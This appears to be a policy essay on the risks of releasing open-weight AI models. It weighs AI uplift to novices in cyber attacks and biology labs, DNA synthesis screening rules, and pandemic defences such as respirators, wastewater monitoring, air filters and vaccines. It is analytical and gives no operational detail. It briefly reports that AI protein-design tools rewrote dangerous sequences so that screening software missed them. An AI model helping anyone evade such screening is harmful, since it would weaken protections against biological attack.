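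AI will most likely help defenders more than attackers on phones, browsers and large cloud services, whose providers update them automatically and employ security teams. It will most likely help attackers more on old and neglected systems, and that advantage could last as long as the equipment does, which may be decades in a water plant.

Supporters of open release add that defenders need open models. Some do, at least in an emergency, as Hugging Face's trouble with closed models in July shows. An organisation also may not be allowed to send records of an attack to an outside company. But small organisations rarely have the staff to run any model, and they gain more from fixes that install automatically.

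### Signs that defence is falling behind

| Indicator | Latest figure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to patch a flaw fully | 43 days, up from 32 | Another rise |
| Known exploited flaws that organisations fully fix | 26%, down from 38% | Another fall |
| Average time from fix to first attack | −7 days, down from −1 | Attacks start still earlier |
| Serious attacks by AI agents that CrowdStrike sees | 126 in October, up from 45 in September | Growth continues for several more months |
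| Reports from Anthropic's scan that maintainers have yet to resolve | 4,866 | The number grows faster than fixes do |
| Cost of turning a fix into an attack with an open model | About $1,000 for Firefox | Falls below $100, or the method works on industrial equipment |

CrowdStrike's count, which Kapko reports, is the most alarming figure but the easiest to misread. It covers only two months and one company's customers, and CrowdStrike may simply have got better at recognising AI agents. The patching figures are more reliable but old. The incidents behind them were seven to 18 months old when Verizon published them in May 2026, so even the most recent were as old as the longest of the usual estimates of the release lag. Companies that scan networks for missing patches could give governments monthly figures for hospitals, utilities and small firms.

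## Preparing defences against biological attack

A software maker can repair millions of machines with one update, but protecting people against a new virus takes vaccines, masks and monitoring that governments need years to build. A contagious pathogen can also keep spreading after the police have caught whoever released it, so one successful attack could do irreversible damage. However, a biological attacker also has to obtain materials and equipment and do skilled work by hand, which gives governments physical points of control that don't depend on the model. For example, a DNA supplier can stop a customer by refusing an order, whether the customer has an open-weight or a closed model.

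### How much AI helps a novice

Language models do very well on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps beginners in a real laboratory, using a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They worked without human guidance for eight weeks on harmless tasks that stood in for the steps of producing a virus.

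Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Pooling the results across tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have slightly hindered the novices or more than doubled their chances. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, but both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

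The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Most of the trial used models released before July 2025, and open-weight models have improved a great deal since then. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. The trial resembled misuse of an open model in that the companies' safety filters were switched off, but it was easier than a real attack because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project.

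A later reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that both poor advice and a lack of practical skill held the novices back. It examined a task that began with choosing the right materials on a computer. In the original count, 56 people in the AI group chose correctly but only 12 of them finished the task, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. However, the participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable combination of materials and method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the practical stage could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). Some of the others might have failed at the practical stage anyway. The reanalysis also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants.

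Computer-based tests show larger effects. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of biological tasks. In a virology test reported in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, novices with AI scored 28%, while the latest models alone scored 55 to 61%. The novices evidently got much less out of the models than the models could offer. That gap may narrow as models get better at handling badly worded questions and users get more practice.

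There is little direct evidence on the newest open-weight models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) included a small trial that compared the company's new open-weight model with Kimi K3. The result wasn't statistically significant, but a small trial can easily miss a real difference. The trial also involved no laboratory work, so it didn't measure how much either model helps there. No published trial appears to have tested 2026 models with novices in a laboratory.

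Biologists disagree about how much protection inexperience gives. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience is a weak basis for security because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. But skill is only one of several obstacles, and more help in the laboratory need not raise the danger in proportion. Forecasters surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a future trial found a fivefold effect, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. A doubling would still be serious, given the possible size of such an outbreak.

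### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers. Suppliers that screen orders use software to compare the requested sequence with known sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and staff review any match. The suppliers also check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason for the order. They can then refuse or report the order.

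On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that makes DNA screening a condition of federal life sciences funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use NIST-verified screening software, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

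Private laboratories, companies and individuals who don't take federal money are exempt. Suppliers may decide to screen everybody, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays a report from *Science* in which Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but called some of its terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it doesn't cover the many benchtop machines already in use. NIST also has a lot to do in a short time, without guaranteed funding.

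Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole American market. Senator Cotton's office lists several large DNA suppliers among the supporters of the Senate version, S. 3741. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter for compulsory screening that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed in June. AI companies have an interest in controls that fall on another industry, but much of that industry wants them too. Responsible suppliers now pay for checks that their competitors can skip. NTI wants Congress to pass a combined bill early in 2027 and the Commerce Department to write binding rules within a year, so even on that schedule the rules would not exist until early 2028.

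Europe was still working on its law at the start of the year. ARI's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026), a brief from a group that campaigns for the American bill, notes that the European Commission's proposed biotechnology law includes screening. The British government published voluntary guidance for suppliers in October 2024. Hopkins's *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers. This would leave out suppliers that don't need those customers.

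Screening software also has to keep up with AI. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI protein-design tools could rewrite the sequences of dangerous proteins so that some screening programs no longer recognised them. The team worked only on computers and made none of the proteins. It told the software makers before publishing, and they improved their programs. The improved versions caught on average about 97% of the designs most likely to keep their function. The work took about ten months, longer than the usual estimates of the release lag. An executive at a DNA supplier concludes in The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening has to become compulsory and technically better.

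Partial coverage is a serious weakness if attackers can try again. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set targets for 2030 on behalf of the funder Sentinel Bio. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose that 80% of suppliers screen and that 90% of those would catch a particular order. Then 72% of all suppliers would stop it. Someone who could approach five suppliers at random without consequences would get past at least one of them with probability

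1 − 0.72⁵ ≈ 81%.

If the first refusal led to a report and an investigation, the chance would be 28%. The duty to report therefore matters almost as much as the quality of the software, and it should apply to every supplier.

### Masks, monitoring and cleaner air

Toner lists several defences that would help if screening failed, including stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring and faster vaccines. These would also help against natural outbreaks, so the money wouldn't be wasted if no attack came. The costs below are mostly rough estimates for the United States.

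Protective equipment lets hospitals, power stations and food suppliers keep working while a disease spreads. In early 2020 the American national stockpile held about 12 million N95 masks, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic might require 3.5 billion. Reusable respirators with replaceable filters would be easier to store in sufficient numbers. At an assumed $30 each, one for each of 30 million essential workers would cost $900 million, before storage and spare filters. A government could probably buy and distribute that many within one to two years, but it could not do so during a pandemic, when other countries would be trying to buy them too.

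Keeping a stockpile full is the harder problem. The United States handed out about 85 million N95 masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and largely failed to replace them.

**Wastewater monitoring** can detect an infection before many people have gone to a doctor. The usual method tests sewage for pathogens that officials have chosen in advance. Broader genetic monitoring reads whatever genetic material is in the sample, so it could also detect unexpected ones, but it costs more per sample and finds rare pathogens less easily. The American wastewater system started in September 2020 and took about two years to reach more than 1,000 sites. Its budget was about $125 million a year in 2025, when the administration proposed a large cut.

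The value of early detection depends on how fast the disease grows. If infections double every five days, finding an outbreak when one person in 10,000 has been infected instead of one in 1,000 gains

5 × log₂(10) ≈ 17 days.

Early warning is useful only if officials have already decided how to respond to an alarm. A mayor with no masks to distribute gains little from two weeks' extra notice.

**Cleaner indoor air** slows any disease that spreads through the air, including one that nobody has identified yet. Portable filters are the quickest method, and schools could install them within a year or two. Putting two $200 filters in each of three million American classrooms would cost $1.2 billion, plus electricity and replacement parts. Better ventilation is more reliable because nobody has to remember to switch it on. But owners usually replace a building's ventilation only every 15 to 20 years,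 so new building standards would take decades to reach most buildings. There is strong evidence that filters remove particles, but less good evidence on how much illness they prevent, because people also catch diseases at home and on the bus.

### Vaccines

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine 326 days later. This was exceptionally fast, and it built on many years of research into related viruses and the vaccine technology. CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccine development, wants to cut the time to 100 days, and sought $3.5 billion for its 2022 to 2026 programme. The 100 days run from the identification of the pathogen to a vaccine that is ready for its first authorisation, so manufacturing enough for everyone would take longer. Meeting the target also depends on years of preparation,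 because researchers must already have developed prototype vaccines for related viruses and factories must be ready to switch production.

A vaccine developed in 100 days would still be too late by itself. If infections doubled every week, 100 infections would grow to about two million in that time. If masks and cleaner air slowed the doubling to once every two weeks, there would be about 14,000. Fast vaccines therefore depend on masks and air-cleaning equipment bought beforehand to slow the spread.

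Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is supposed to speed up vaccine research and stop AI from helping anyone make a biological weapon. Preventing misuse will be awkward if it means criticising OpenAI and Anthropic, since they help fund the lab.

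### What has to start before the evidence is in

AISI estimated a release lag of four to seven months for hacking. The lag for help with biology may differ, but every defence in the table takes longer than seven months to prepare.

| Defence | Rough cost | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Screening for federally funded buyers | No total available; suppliers pay much of it | 29 months, from the May 2025 executive order to full effect |
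| Reusable respirators | $900 million for 30 million workers | 1–2 years |
| Wastewater monitoring | About $125 million a year | About 2 years |
| Portable air filters in classrooms | $1.2 billion | 1–2 years |
| Better ventilation in most buildings | Unknown, but much higher | Decades |
| Vaccines within 100 days | $3.5 billion sought over five years | Several years |

Confirming the danger also takes time. Hong and colleagues started their trial in late June 2025 and published the results almost eight months later. By the time a trial like this is published, an open-weight model will probably have matched the closed models it tested. Governments therefore have to start funding stockpiles, monitoring, air filters and vaccine preparation, and start making laws on screening, while they have only forecasts of the danger. Once the danger is confirmed, they can still distribute the stockpiles,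 tighten checks on suppliers and, when they know the pathogen, start work on a vaccine.

The buffer may already have run out for one of these defences, the American screening policy. OpenAI began treating a closed model as "High" capability in biology in July 2025. If open-weight models followed seven months later, they reached a similar level in February 2026, 20 months before the policy takes full effect. OpenAI chose that classification as a precaution, though, so it doesn't prove that the model could help a novice succeed in the laboratory.

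The case for delaying an open release is stronger in biology than in cyber security, because a country can't undo a pandemic the way a hospital can restore its computers from a backup. Defenders also lose less from a delay. Vaccine developers are fewer and easier to vet than the volunteers who maintain open-source software, so a company can give them supervised access while it withholds the weights. Small laboratories in poorer countries may have more trouble getting that access, and a fair scheme would have to include them.

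A delay is also easier to justify when a particular defence is due soon. Suppose a trial confirmed in January 2027 that a closed model greatly helped novices in the laboratory. If open-weight models lagged by four to seven months from that date, one would match it between May and August. Delaying its release by two to five months would keep the weights private until the screening policy took full effect in October. The delay would protect much less against a buyer without federal funding, whose supplier might still not have to screen.

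No plausible delay in publishing a model would last long enough to rebuild ventilation systems or prepare vaccines from scratch. Developers might be able to publish without waiting if they filtered specialised biology out of the training data and the knowledge was hard enough to restore. The reasons to delay are weak for a model that gives novices no more help than those already public, and governments would do better to use the time to extend screening to every buyer.
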